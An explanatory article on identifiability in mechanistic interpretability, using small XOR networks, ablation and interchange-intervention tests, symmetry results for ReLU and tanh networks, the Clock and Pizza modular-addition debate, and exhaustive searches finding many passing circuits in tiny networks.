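# Impossibility results for interpretability: can a neural network have one correct mechanistic explanation?

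## What would make a mechanistic explanation unique?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network turns its inputs into outputs. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares this work to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. Researchers look for an algorithm that a person can follow and for the parts of the network that carry it out.

Some interpretability researchers have begun to ask whether a network has only one correct mechanistic explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) searched very small networks exhaustively and found many conflicting explanations that passed the field's tests. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if there are no limits on the mapping between algorithm and network, every algorithm that solves a task fits every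 network that solves the same task, provided the network meets a few mild conditions. How much these results imply depends on what counts as an explanation and when two explanations really disagree.

### Two small networks for one task

A neural network is a long arithmetic formula built from simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a simple function to the sum to get its activation. The neurons form an input layer, one or more hidden layers, and an output layer. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the outputs are right. After training, the weights stay the same, while the activations change with every input.

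XOR, or "exclusive or", is a convenient example. It takes two inputs, a and b, each either 0 or 1, and gives 1 when exactly one of them is 1. In *Lecture 2, Part 1*, Grosse designs a network for it with two hidden neurons. One detects whether at least one input is 1, the other detects whether both are, and the output neuron switches on when only the first is active. Lecture slides by Cinar and Gaussier (2020), *Multilayer Perceptrons (MLP)*, reproduce a textbook version whose hidden neurons use the function max(0, x), which turns negative sums into zero. The hidden activations are h₁ = max(0, a + b) and h₂ = max(0, a + b − 1), and the output is h₁ − 2h₂. The input (1, 1) gives h₁ = 2, h₂ = 1 and an output of 0, while (0, 1) gives h₁ = 1, h₂ = 0 and an output of 1.

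There is another way to do it. The textbook chapter *Feedforward Neural Networks* builds a network for "if x then y else z". Put a for x, NOT b for y and b for z, simplify the output to a sum, and the result is a second XOR network, with hidden activations g₁ = max(0, a − b) and g₂ = max(0, b − a) and output g₁ + g₂. Both networks give the right answer on all four inputs, which makes them functionally equivalent. They correspond to different formulas:

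- (a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b)
- (a AND NOT b) OR (NOT a AND b)

| a | b | a OR b | a AND b | a AND NOT b | NOT a AND b | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No renaming of the intermediate values turns one formula into the other, because they distinguish different cases. In the OR/AND formula, the intermediate values are the same for (0, 1) and (1, 0), so you can't tell from them which input was on. In the other formula, the intermediate values differ between those two cases but are the same for (0, 0) and (1, 1).

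Someone given either of these networks could read the formula off the weights, but trained networks are rarely that easy to read. In the same chapter, a two-neuron network trained on "if x then y else z" has a hidden neuron that computes max(0, 2.47x + 0.0000236y − 2.74z + 2.74), and other training runs can give quite different weights. According to the chapter, it is difficult to explain why even this network works. Proposed explanations therefore need to be tested.

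### The "what", the "where" and how to test them

Méloux and colleagues divide a mechanistic explanation into a "what", the algorithm the network runs, and a "where", the parts that run it. For the network with h₁ and h₂, the "what" is the OR/AND formula, and the "where" is h₁ for a OR b and h₂ for a AND b.

The proposed "what" is a candidate algorithm: a small causal model with input variables, output variables and named intermediate variables, each computed from the ones before it. A circuit is a subset of the network's neurons and connections that contains at least one path from input to output. A mapping translates activations into values of the algorithm's variables. Since h₁ can be 0, 1 or 2 and a OR b can only be 0 or 1, the mapping here translates 0 to 0 and both 1 and 2 to 1. Méloux and colleagues ask that a mapping be consistent, meaning that running a step of the network and then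 translating gives the same result as translating first and then running the matching step of the algorithm.

Researchers who start with the "where" look for a circuit first and interpret it afterwards. Their basic tool is ablation, which removes a component or overwrites its activation to see what changes. Setting h₂ to zero in the XOR network changes the outputs for the four inputs to 0, 1, 1 and 2. If any output above one half counts as a 1, the network now computes OR. It disagrees with the full network on one input in four, so the circuit without h₂ has a circuit error of 0.25. Zero is a crude replacement because it can put a network into a state it never otherwise enters. Resampling ablation, which *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* also describes, instead substitutes the activation from another input of the same task. A circuit is faithful if the behaviour remains when everything outside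 the circuit is ablated in these ways.

Other researchers begin with the "what", a candidate algorithm, and look for places in the network that behave like its variables. Their main tool is the interchange intervention. They run the network on one input, the source, and record an internal value. Then they run it on another input, the base, and replace the corresponding value with the recorded one. They do the same to the matching variable in the algorithm and compare the network's output with the algorithm's.

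We can test the claim that h₂ carries a AND b by using (1, 1) as the base and (0, 1) as the source. On the base, h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 1. On the source, h₂ = 0. Copying that 0 into the base run gives an output of 2 − 2 × 0 = 2, which counts as a 1. In the algorithm, a OR b is 1 on the base and a AND b takes the source's value of 0, so the result is 1 AND NOT 0 = 1. The network and the algorithm therefore agree on a case that no real input produces, h₁ = 2 together with h₂ = 0.

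Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree. The four inputs give 16 ordered pairs of base and source for each of the two intermediate variables, and the OR/AND formula matches this network on all 32 swaps. The rival formula fails. If a AND NOT b is mapped to h₁, with (0, 0) as the base and (0, 1) as the source, the algorithm predicts 0 but the network outputs 1. The two agree on only 10 of the 16 pairs, whether the variable is mapped to h₁ or h₂. A more complex mapping would not help, because the hidden layer has the same values for (0, 1) and (1, 0), so those values can't be used to determine which input was on.

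A network can also answer every input correctly and still have an IIA below 100%. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a network that computes a AND b with two hidden neurons, one meant to carry a and the other b. The network is right on all four inputs, but its IIA is 81.25% because 6 of the 32 swaps produce the wrong output. One of these swaps combines the values 0.45 and 0.5, whose sum is just below the 1 needed to switch the output on. A single training step on a swap of this kind raised the IIA to 100% without changing the network's answers on the four inputs.

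Geiger and colleagues wrote that an algorithm with an IIA of 1 explains how the network does in fact achieve its behaviour. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, treats each successful swap only as evidence for the hypothesis. The two readings differ on whether a rival algorithm could also pass. The obvious rival failed in the hand-built XOR network, but Méloux and colleagues found that trained networks usually have rivals that pass.

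### Identifiability

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the evidence and the assumptions together leave only one possible value for it. Suppose a scale shows only the combined weight of two parcels, u + v. If it shows 10 kilograms, the parcels may weigh 3 and 7, or 4 and 6, and weighing the pair again cannot determine which.

*Identification in Parametric Models* (Rothenberg, 1971) turned this into a general test. It uses the information matrix, which measures how sensitive the distribution of the data is to the unknowns. Under weak regularity conditions, the unknowns are identifiable, at least among nearby values, exactly when this matrix has an inverse. If the scale's readings are normally distributed around u + v with a variance of 1, all four entries of the matrix for a single reading are 1. Its determinant is 1 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 0, so it has no inverse. Taking more readings multiplies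 every entry by the same number, so the determinant stays zero.

The sum u + v is identifiable even though u and v are not. Dufour and Hsiao (2008), in the dictionary article *identification*, call a function of the unknowns identifiable if it has the same value in every case that cannot be told apart using the data. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, apply this idea to neural networks. Evidence narrows the hypotheses to an equivalence class, a set that the available experiments cannot distinguish. Sometimes the members of the class differ only in the order or scale of their variables, and then it doesn't matter which one is right. The class also depends on which experiments are available. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, which cannot be told apart by looking at them or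 weighing them but can be with a magnet.

Méloux and colleagues borrowed the term from Rothenberg and applied it to explanations. They say a method of interpretation has this property if only one explanation meets its standards of validity. The analogy with the parcels is imperfect, because there the two numbers exist but the scale doesn't show them, whereas a researcher with full access to a neural network can read every weight and activation. The standards may still not determine which translation of all those numbers into an algorithm is the right one.

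### When two explanations conflict

Many differences between explanations are harmless. If one person says that h₂ detects "both on" and another says that it detects "not both", with 0 and 1 exchanged, they have described the same mechanism. De Morgan's laws produce similar duplicates. For example, NOT ((a AND b) OR NOT (a OR b)) is the OR/AND formula with some of its values flipped. The number of rival explanations therefore depends on which ones are treated as duplicates. Méloux and colleagues ignored exchanges of 0 and 1 when they interpreted circuits.

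Explanations can also differ in their level of detail. It is true both that h₁ counts how many inputs are on and that it detects whether any are, but the second description is coarser. Explanations can also answer different questions, so an account of how a language model chooses pronouns does not compete with an account of how it adds numbers.

Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible only if they have the same target and simplify the network in the same way, but describe different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places. The two XOR formulas conflict in this sense if both are offered as accounts of one network at the level of single logic gates. Explanations that differ only in location can both be true, because a network might contain two working copies of an algorithm. They contradict each other only if each is meant to include all the parts that matter.

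### Four claims that are easy to confuse

People arguing about uniqueness tend to conflate four claims: that a network's behaviour does not determine its mechanism, that current tests do not narrow the candidates to one explanation, that any algorithm can fit any network, and that no correct explanation exists. The formal results are relevant to the first three, but the last needs further argument.

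The least controversial claim is that a network's behaviour does not determine its mechanism. The two XOR networks are enough to show this, and it is why researchers intervene on a network's internals.

The claim about current tests is stronger, because it holds even if the researcher can make those interventions. A good score shows that an explanation fits the results of the interventions, but other explanations may fit them too. Lin and Liu (2026) write in *Position* that "Validation is not identification." They examined ten interpretability papers, and none had a section stating the assumptions under which its causal claims would follow. Eight wholly or partly substituted a test score for those assumptions. Lin and Liu chose the papers by hand, so the count is weak evidence of how common this practice is, but the sample includes some of the field's best-known work. As a smaller sign of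 the same problem, Méloux and colleagues note that papers routinely claim to have found "the circuit" for a behaviour.

The claim that any algorithm can fit is the closest to the theorem of Sutter and colleagues, but it leaves out the theorem's conditions. The algorithm and the network must both give the right outputs, and every layer of the network must keep different inputs distinct. The hand-built network with h₁ and h₂ does not meet this last condition, so the theorem does not cover it, and the rival formula's failure there is not a counterexample. The theorem also proves only that a suitable mapping exists. It does not guarantee that anyone could learn the mapping from limited data, or that a learned mapping would work on new inputs.

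A network could still have a correct explanation despite these results. Each parcel has a definite weight, whatever the scale shows, and Joshi and colleagues explicitly say that identifiability concerns what one can recover from evidence, not what exists. A sceptic could reply that networks differ from parcels because every number in a network is already in view, so there may be no further fact for a better test to find. That reply depends on a view about what it takes for a network to run an algorithm, which no theorem about tests supplies. Even if passing the tests is all it takes, a network with several passing explanations has several correct ones rather than none.

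## Can a network's behaviour reveal its mechanism?

Edward Moore studied a version of this problem in "Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines" (1956), a set of thought experiments on machines with a finite number of internal states. The experimenter presses buttons to change the machine's state and sees only its output. *Inexhaustible uncertainty*, a text from the University of Auckland, gives one of Moore's theorems, which states that for some machines, an experimenter can tell any two states apart but can never find out which state the machine started in.

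A machine with four states, A to D, shows how this can happen. Its light is on in state D and off in the other three. Button 0 moves A to D, B to A and C to D. Button 1 moves A to C, B to C and C to D. Suppose the light is off at the start. If the experimenter presses 0 first, A and C both lead to D, and no later press can tell them apart. If the experimenter presses 1 first, A and B both lead to C and cannot be told apart either. Each first press erases a distinction that the other would have revealed. With a second copy of the machine in the same starting state, the experimenter could press 0 on one and 1 on the other, and the two lights would identify that state.

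Testing a machine from outside cannot settle how it works inside, however many copies are available. MIT OpenCourseWare describes a box with a light and two buttons, one that turns the light on and one that turns it off. A machine with two states would behave this way, but so would one with three states, one "on" and two "off", that alternated between its "off" states each time someone pressed the off button. The light would behave the same forever. A box that changed its behaviour only after a secret run of twenty presses would probably also go undetected in an hour of testing. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' entry *Automata, experiments with*, no algorithm can work out every machine of this general kind from outside if the number of states is unknown, although experimenters can still work out a large share of them.

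Applied to neural networks, the argument runs as follows:

1. Two networks can give the same output for every input and still run different algorithms.
2. A complete record of inputs and outputs would be identical for both.
3. So no such record can show which of the two algorithms a given network runs.
4. A mechanistic explanation has to name the algorithm, so inputs and outputs alone cannot establish one.

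The steps follow from one another, and the two XOR networks seem to be enough to support step 1. Concluding that nobody can discover a network's mechanism requires an extra premise, that inputs and outputs are the only evidence. How often step 1 is true also matters, because mathematicians have proved that a network's function sometimes determines its weights.

### Different weights, same function

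Many neural networks use the function max(0, x) from the XOR examples, called ReLU, short for "rectified linear unit". Two simple changes to a ReLU network's weights never affect its outputs. One is to reorder the neurons within a hidden layer, moving their weights with them. The other is to multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number c and divide its outgoing weights by c.

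The network with h₁ = max(0, a + b), h₂ = max(0, a + b − 1) and output h₁ − 2h₂ computes XOR. Multiplying the incoming weights and bias of h₂ by c = 3 changes the neuron to max(0, 3a + 3b − 3), and dividing its outgoing weight by 3 changes the output to h₁ − (2/3)h₂. On the input (1, 1), the activation of h₂ rises from 1 to 3, but the output is still 2 − (2/3) × 3 = 0. On (0, 1), h₂ is still 0 and the output is still 1. This works for every positive c because max(0, cz) equals c × max(0, z), so the division exactly undoes the multiplication. It fails for negative c because the neuron would switch on where it used to be off.

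These two changes affect only order and scale, and the rescaled neuron still detects whether both inputs are on. They prove that different weights can compute the same function, but they don't change the algorithm.

### When the function determines the weights

The first strong results in the other direction concern networks that use tanh, a smooth S-shaped function with values between −1 and 1. Grillo and Montúfar (2026) summarise them in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*. Sussmann gave conditions in 1992 under which the smallest network for a given function is unique. Fefferman gave conditions in 1994 under which the function determines both the weights and the architecture, meaning the number and size of the layers. In both cases, the network is unique only up to simple symmetries, which for tanh are reordering neurons within a layer and flipping signs. Signs can be flipped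 because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), so 2 tanh(3x + 1) equals −2 tanh(−3x − 1).

Sussmann's result requires the smallest network that computes the function, because a larger one can contain redundant neurons. Suppose two hidden neurons have identical incoming weights, and their outgoing weights are u and v. Together they add (u + v)h to the output, where h is their shared activation. The function therefore depends on the sum u + v and cannot determine u and v separately. Merging the two neurons into one with outgoing weight u + v removes the ambiguity.

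The weights of a ReLU network are easier to see in its output, which is made of flat pieces with a crease wherever a neuron switches on or off. In the first XOR network, the creases run along the lines a + b = 0 and a + b = 1. The second, whose output is max(0, a − b) + max(0, b − a), has a single crease along a = b. The two networks are functionally equivalent when the inputs are zeros and ones, as in the XOR task, but their outputs can differ on fractional inputs. At a = b = 0.5, the first network's output is 1 and the second's is 0.

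In deeper networks, the creases of later neurons bend where they cross the creases of earlier ones, which reveals the order of the layers. Rolnick and Kording (2020) used this geometry to reconstruct the weights of some ReLU networks, up to reordering and rescaling. In *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks*, Phuong and Lampert (2020) proved that if layers never get wider from input to output, reordering and rescaling are the only changes to the weights that always preserve the function. In *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023) proved that if every hidden layer is at least as wide as the input, a sizeable region of the possible weight settings has no symmetries beyond these.

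Grillo and Montúfar extended this to almost every ReLU architecture. If the input and all hidden layers have a width of at least two, there is a region of weight settings where the function determines the weights and biases up to reordering and rescaling the hidden neurons. The number of independent ways to vary the function is therefore the number of weights and biases minus the number of hidden neurons, because each hidden neuron has one scale that can change without affecting the function. The XOR architecture, with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output, has nine weights and biases if the output neuron has a bias, so its function can vary in seven independent ways.

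All of these theorems guarantee that identifiable settings exist, but a particular network may still have what Grigsby and colleagues call hidden symmetries. One cause is a pair of neurons in neighbouring layers that are never active at the same time. Suppose one layer contains p = max(0, x) and r = max(0, −x), and the next contains q = max(0, r − kp), with k positive. When x is positive, r is 0, so q is 0 for any k. When x is negative, p is 0, so q equals r for any k. Nobody can therefore determine k from the network's outputs.

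Grigsby and colleagues also estimated how common hidden symmetries are. They generated 5,000 random weight settings for each of several architectures and counted the independent ways in which small changes to the weights changed the function. A count below the maximum suggests a hidden symmetry. In networks of depth 4, the count reached its maximum for 25% of settings at width 5, 48% at width 10 and 66% at width 15. At depth 6, the shares at the same widths were 1%, 3% and 5%. The true shares may be higher because the method can miss some of the independent ways. The networks were also untrained, and training could change the shares. Still, depth seems to make full recovery of the weights unusual.

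Removing redundant neurons solves the problem for Sussmann's tanh networks, but Grillo and Montúfar proved that it doesn't always work for ReLU networks. They constructed a region of weight settings in which no smaller version of the network could compute the same function, yet the weights could still vary continuously without changing that function.

The recovery theorems also assume that the experimenter knows the function on a continuous range of inputs. *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of their Identifiability* (2021) considers the harder case of recovering weights from finitely many samples. Language models receive text as tokens from a fixed list, so their ordinary inputs are more like the four corners of the XOR task than a continuous plane. Even a perfect recovery would only give the experimenter the weights, which an interpreter with a copy of the network already has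 and still needs to explain.

### Looking inside: modular addition

The main reply to the argument from functional equivalence is that interpreters, unlike Moore's experimenter, can read every weight, restart the network from the same state as often as they like, and overwrite any activation. Two networks with the same outputs can respond differently to the same intervention. In the example with p, q and r, interpreters can find out what k does without reading it. They run the network on x = −1 and copy in the value of p from a run on x = 1. This makes p and r both 1, which never happens on a real input, and q is then 0.5 if k = 0.5 but 0 if k = 2.

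The best-known test of whether a network's behaviour reveals its mechanism uses modular addition, which wraps round like the hours on a clock. Three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to add numbers modulo 59. For each pair of numbers a and b, the network computes a score, called a logit, for each of the 59 possible answers and picks the answer with the highest score. A lookup table with 59 × 59 = 3,481 entries would give the same answers, so an observer can learn very little about the network's method from its correct answers.

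These networks first turn each number into an embedding, a list of learned coordinates. In the networks that Zhong and colleagues analysed most closely, the embeddings formed circles. The number t was at the angle wt, where w = 2πk/59 and k is a whole number that sets the spacing. Nanda and colleagues had already described how a network could add on such a circle, a method that became known as the Clock algorithm. Zhong and colleagues proposed that some of their networks used another method, which they called the Pizza algorithm.

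The Clock algorithm adds the two angles. On a 12-hour dial each hour takes up 30°, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The angles add up to 390°, the same direction as 30°, or 1 o'clock. A network has only the coordinates of the two points, which are the cosines and sines of their angles, so it has to use the identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and the matching one for sines. This means multiplying a coordinate of a by a coordinate of b. A transformer can do this with attention, the part of the network that controls how much information passes on from each input. Each candidate answer c then gets the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the right answer.

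The Pizza algorithm averages the two points. On the 12-hour dial, the midpoint between 10 and 3 is inside the circle, in the direction of 15°. The midpoint between 6 and 7, which also add up to 1, is in the direction of 195°, on the opposite side of the centre. Both midpoints are on one line through the centre, and so is the midpoint of every other pair that adds up to 1. Each possible answer has its own line with a pair of opposite pizza slices around it, so the network has to find the slice that contains the midpoint to get the answer.

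The network can approximately double an angle using absolute values instead of multiplying the inputs, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t for every angle t. Doubling sends both 15° and 195° to 30°, the position of 1 o'clock. Two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value, since |z| = max(0, z) + max(0, −z), and the second XOR network works this way.

The Pizza algorithm has a weakness that makes it detectable. Its score for a candidate answer c is the Clock score multiplied by |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, a factor that depends on how far apart the inputs are. On the 12-hour dial, the factor is 0.97 for 6 and 7 but 0.26 for 10 and 3. It is 0 for numbers opposite each other, because their midpoint is always the centre and so doesn't identify their sum. For example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although the pairs add up to 8 and 10. Networks compensate by using several circles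 with different spacings, so that numbers opposite each other on one circle are not opposite on another.

Zhong and colleagues compared a network with ordinary learned attention to one whose attention was fixed at a constant value. Both gave the right answer every time, but internal measurements separated them:

| Measurement | Learned attention (Clock) | Constant attention (Pizza) |
|---|---|---|
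| Gradient symmetricity | 33.36% | 99.37% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| Accuracy using only the three main circles | 100% | 91.4% |

Gradient symmetricity compares how a logit responds to small changes in the embedding of a and in the embedding of b. The Pizza algorithm uses only the sum of the two embeddings, so the responses match. In the Clock algorithm, the effect of each input depends on the other, and the responses generally differ. Distance irrelevance measures how much the score of the right answer varies among pairs with the same difference a − b, relative to how much it varies overall. A low value means the difference largely determines the score, as in the Pizza formula.

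Zhong and colleagues also restricted the embeddings to one circle at a time and compared the logits with both formulas. In the network with constant attention, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation and the Clock formula about 75%. This is fairly strong evidence because the formula predicts all 59 logits for every pair of inputs, including those for wrong answers.

Some of this evidence comes from the network's behaviour. Anyone who could see the logits could calculate distance irrelevance without access to the weights. The two networks are functionally equivalent if the output is the chosen answer, but not if it is the full list of logits. As with the fractional inputs to the XOR networks, a more detailed record of behaviour rules out more mechanisms.

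Which algorithm a network learned seemed to depend on its architecture. When Zhong and colleagues gradually increased the strength of learned attention, networks switched fairly abruptly from Pizza to Clock, and wider networks switched at higher strengths. Some networks seemed to combine the two algorithms. Others fitted neither. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that learned the task perfectly had circular embeddings. The rest arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for future work.

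### One algorithm or two?

Researchers looked inside two networks that gave the same answers and found two different algorithms, which seemed to vindicate the reply. Two papers from 2025, with several authors in common, challenge the finding that the algorithms were different.

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue that Clock and Pizza networks carry out the same, more abstract algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. By the exact theorem, since 91 = 7 × 13, a number from 0 to 90 is fixed by its remainders on division by 7 and by 13. For example, if the remainders are 3 and 10, the number has to be 10. So you can add modulo 91 by adding modulo 7 and modulo 13, then finding the one number from 0 to 90 that has both resulting remainders.

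The number 59 is prime, so it has no such factors. McCracken and colleagues propose that networks use approximate groups instead. Each neuron responds to numbers that are close together when placed around a circle at a certain spacing, or frequency. Several answers may look plausible on one circle, but only the right answer does well on all the circles. They prove that the number of frequencies needed for the right answer to win clearly grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. In their simplified model, where each frequency adds at most 1 to an answer's score, their formula implies that six random frequencies are enough for addition modulo 59. The right answer then beats every other by more than 0.6 with a probability of at least 95%. This fits well with earlier research, which found three to seven frequencies in trained networks of this kind.

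To test the account, they replaced the values entering each neuron with fitted sine waves. Plain feedforward networks with up to four hidden layers kept perfect accuracy after this replacement, across a wide range of training settings. In transformers, simple waves in a and b were enough for the first layer, but later layers also needed waves in a + b.

This account and that of Zhong and colleagues can both be true. McCracken and colleagues compare their abstract algorithm to breadth-first search, a standard way of exploring a graph that programmers can implement with a queue or a linked list. In this analogy, Clock and Pizza would be two implementations of one strategy. But the abstract description rules out less. Under their definition, an approximate group can be large enough to contain every number, and they acknowledge that any neuron with a wave-shaped response satisfies their central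 theorem, so the fitted waves are better evidence for the account than the theorem is.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) conclude that the Clock algorithm is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice", which conflicts with the earlier paper. They examined one Clock network and one Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published, looking at the values entering the first layer of ReLU neurons. In each network they took a group of neurons with the same frequency. Two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation in both groups, and the points formed the same flat disc, the shape that comes from adding the two embeddings. The Clock algorithm would produce a circle at this stage.

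Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues support this with a theorem and with measurements on hundreds of trained networks. In the theorem, the value entering each neuron is a wave in a plus a wave in b, both with the same frequency. The neurons together trace out the disc if the peaks of the two waves line up, and a torus (the surface of a doughnut) if the peaks are independent. Neither case can produce the Clock's circle. In the trained networks, the peaks mostly lined up, whether attention was learned or constant. The researchers also recalculated the two measures from 2023 over every combination of a, b and c, and found that neither measure always distinguished the two designs.

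The evidence from Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues shows that the two designs are very similar, but not that they are the same. Gradient symmetricity still differed strongly between them on average. A few neurons in the networks with learned attention also contain an extra wave in a + b, the term that the Clock algorithm would produce. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues treat this wave as a minor effect of attention, but someone who started from the Clock account might call the same neurons a weak Clock running alongside a Pizza. Researchers have given similarly conflicting accounts of networks that learn other kinds of group multiplication.

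Everyone in this dispute had access to every weight, and both groups studied some of the same files. More measurement can resolve part of their disagreement, such as how much of the first layer depends on a + b. But researchers still have to decide how coarse a description should be, and when a small extra term turns one algorithm into a mixture of two. They also have to choose how to translate weights and activations into the variables of an algorithm, because the network doesn't come with those labels.

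The argument from functional equivalence can therefore be restated in a stronger form, with weights, activations and the results of every intervention in place of inputs and outputs. The question is then whether two incompatible explanations can still fit all the evidence. Answering it for a trained network requires listing the possible explanations and testing each one, which is practical only if the network is tiny.

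## How many explanations fit one small network?

Méloux and colleagues ran this kind of search on small networks trained to compute XOR and other Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are all 0 or 1. A network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output neuron has 6 + 9 + 3 = 18 connections. Each connection can be in or out of a circuit, which gives 2¹⁸ = 262,144 subsets to check. Adding one neuron to each hidden layer raises this to 28 connections and about 268 million subsets.

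Méloux and colleagues wanted to find out whether the tests researchers already use rule out all but one explanation. They call starting with the circuit "where-then-what" and starting with the algorithm "what-then-where". Each strategy could produce more than one answer at each of its two stages, so they ran four searches.

### The four searches

The first where-then-what search deleted parts of a network trained on XOR and found 85 different circuits with a circuit error of zero.

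The second search looked for interpretations of each circuit, or ways to label its neurons as logic gates. A label fits a neuron if some threshold separates the activations that stand for 0 from those that stand for 1. The labels must also be consistent, so that running the gates as an algorithm reproduces what the neurons do.

In the earlier network, with output h₁ − 2h₂, the consistency check rules out reading h₁ as an AND gate. On the inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), h₁ has the activations 0, 1, 1 and 2. A threshold between 0 and 1 makes it an OR gate, and a threshold between 1 and 2 makes it an AND gate. The activations of h₂ are 0, 0, 0 and 1, so it can only be an AND gate. If both neurons were AND gates, both would have the value 0 on (0, 0) and (0, 1), but the network outputs 0 on the first input and 1 on the second. No gate can give two different outputs for the same values,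 so h₁ has to be an OR gate.

The check was much less decisive in the trained network. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, for a total of about 45,500 circuit-interpretation pairs.

The what-then-where searches scored candidate algorithms by IIA. The third search tested whether more than one algorithm could reach a perfect score, and the fourth tested whether one algorithm could do so in more than one place. Méloux and colleagues tested only two algorithms for XOR, and both reached a perfect score. Together they had 159 perfect minimal mappings, so at least one algorithm fitted in 80 or more places. A minimal mapping contains no smaller mapping that also works, so adding unnecessary neurons to a working mapping cannot have inflated this total.

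A finite search like this can refute the claim that passing the tests guarantees a unique explanation, because a single network with two passing explanations is a counterexample. It can't prove that anything holds for all networks. The counterexample didn't require an exhaustive search, but the full count shows how much an ordinary search can miss. A method that stops at the first good circuit would have found one of the 85 without revealing that the other 84 existed.

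XOR is also an unusually easy test to pass. Only 16 Boolean functions take two inputs, so a circuit that answered at random would match XOR one time in 16. A fair objection is that fewer candidates might pass on a task with more inputs.

### Wider layers and harder tasks

For a larger task, Méloux and colleagues searched the last few layers of a network trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digit images, and found 3,209 valid circuits. Luck is much less likely to account for this result than it was with four inputs. But those layers receive images that the rest of the network has already processed, so the result provides little evidence about the earlier layers.

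In the small networks, the number of explanations grew as the layers widened from two neurons to five. Some growth is expected because a wider network has far more subsets to test, so the count can rise even if a smaller share of them pass. The number fell when one network had to learn several gates at once, presumably because the gates had to share the same few neurons. Changing the amount of noise in training or the loss cutoff (the level of error at which training stopped) did not eliminate the problem.

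*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, a 2026 workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, looked more closely at when equivalent circuits arise, also using small networks and Boolean tasks. Methods that encourage sparsity correlated only weakly with uniqueness, even though a network with fewer active connections might be expected to have fewer rival circuits. One such method was L1 regularisation, which penalises large weights and pushes many of them to zero. Wider hidden layers significantly increased the number of equivalent circuits, as Méloux and colleagues had found.

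Task complexity strongly predicted non-uniqueness. On simpler tasks, networks had only one causal pathway, but their circuits were more redundant. The number of circuits can therefore rise while the number of separate mechanisms falls. Some of the 85 circuits in the XOR network may be the same mechanism with a few extra parts.

### How many of the circuits are duplicates?

A hand-built example makes the problem easier to see. Take the network with output h₁ − 2h₂ and add an exact copy of each hidden neuron, with the same weights. The output doubles, but any value above one half still counts as a 1, so the network still computes XOR. Now delete some of the four hidden neurons and check the answers:

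| Neurons kept | Output on (0, 0) | Output on (0, 1) or (1, 0) | Output on (1, 1) | Computes XOR? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One h₁ and one h₂ (4 ways) | 0 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| One h₁ and both h₂ (2 ways) | 0 | 1 | −2 | Yes |
| Both h₁ and one h₂ (2 ways) | 0 | 2 | 2 | No |
| All four | 0 | 2 | 0 | Yes |

Every other subset fails because it lacks either an h₁ or an h₂. That leaves seven perfect circuits, three of which contain a smaller perfect circuit. The other four have two neurons each and run the same algorithm, the OR/AND formula. All seven circuits therefore implement the same algorithm, and they differ in which neurons they use only because the network has spare copies.

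Choosing the sparsest circuit would not give a single explanation, because four circuits are equally sparse. It would also give a misleading account of this network, which uses all four neurons. Ties occur in trained networks too. In the 2026 series of posts "Which Circuit is it?", an XOR network had perfect circuits with the same number of connections but different wiring. Many of its perfect circuits also did not contain one another, so removing every perfect circuit that contained a smaller one would still have left several.

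The duplicates in *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness* and in the doubled network are fairly harmless, but some rival circuits are not. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) compared the behavior of circuits produced by different but defensible choices of analysis and found that they were not functionally interchangeable.

### Deleting a neuron or replacing its value

The number of circuits also depends on how we treat the neurons outside the circuit. Suppose we keep one h₁ and one h₂ in the doubled network and, instead of deleting the other two neurons, give them the values they take on another input. If the input is (0, 0) and the replacement values come from (0, 1), the kept neurons contribute 0 and the other two contribute 1, so the output is 1, which is wrong. Each of the six smaller circuits fails on some replacement of this kind, and only the full set of four neurons passes.

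All four neurons have an activation of 0 on the input (0, 0), so deleting them is the same as replacing their values with those from that input. Deleting them therefore tests only one of the four possible replacements.

The effect of deleting a neuron also depends on how the neuron represents its answer. One neuron might be 1 when both inputs are on and 0 otherwise, while another is 0 when both are on and 1 otherwise. With suitable changes to the later weights, they do the same job. But setting the first to zero sends the rest of the network the signal for "not both", while setting the second to zero sends the signal for "both". Swapping in a neuron's value from another input has the same effect whichever of the two neurons the network uses.

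The choice of intervention also matters outside toy networks. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of particular groups of neurons in pre-trained language models. Setting activations to zero and resampling them led to completely different conclusions about the same neurons.

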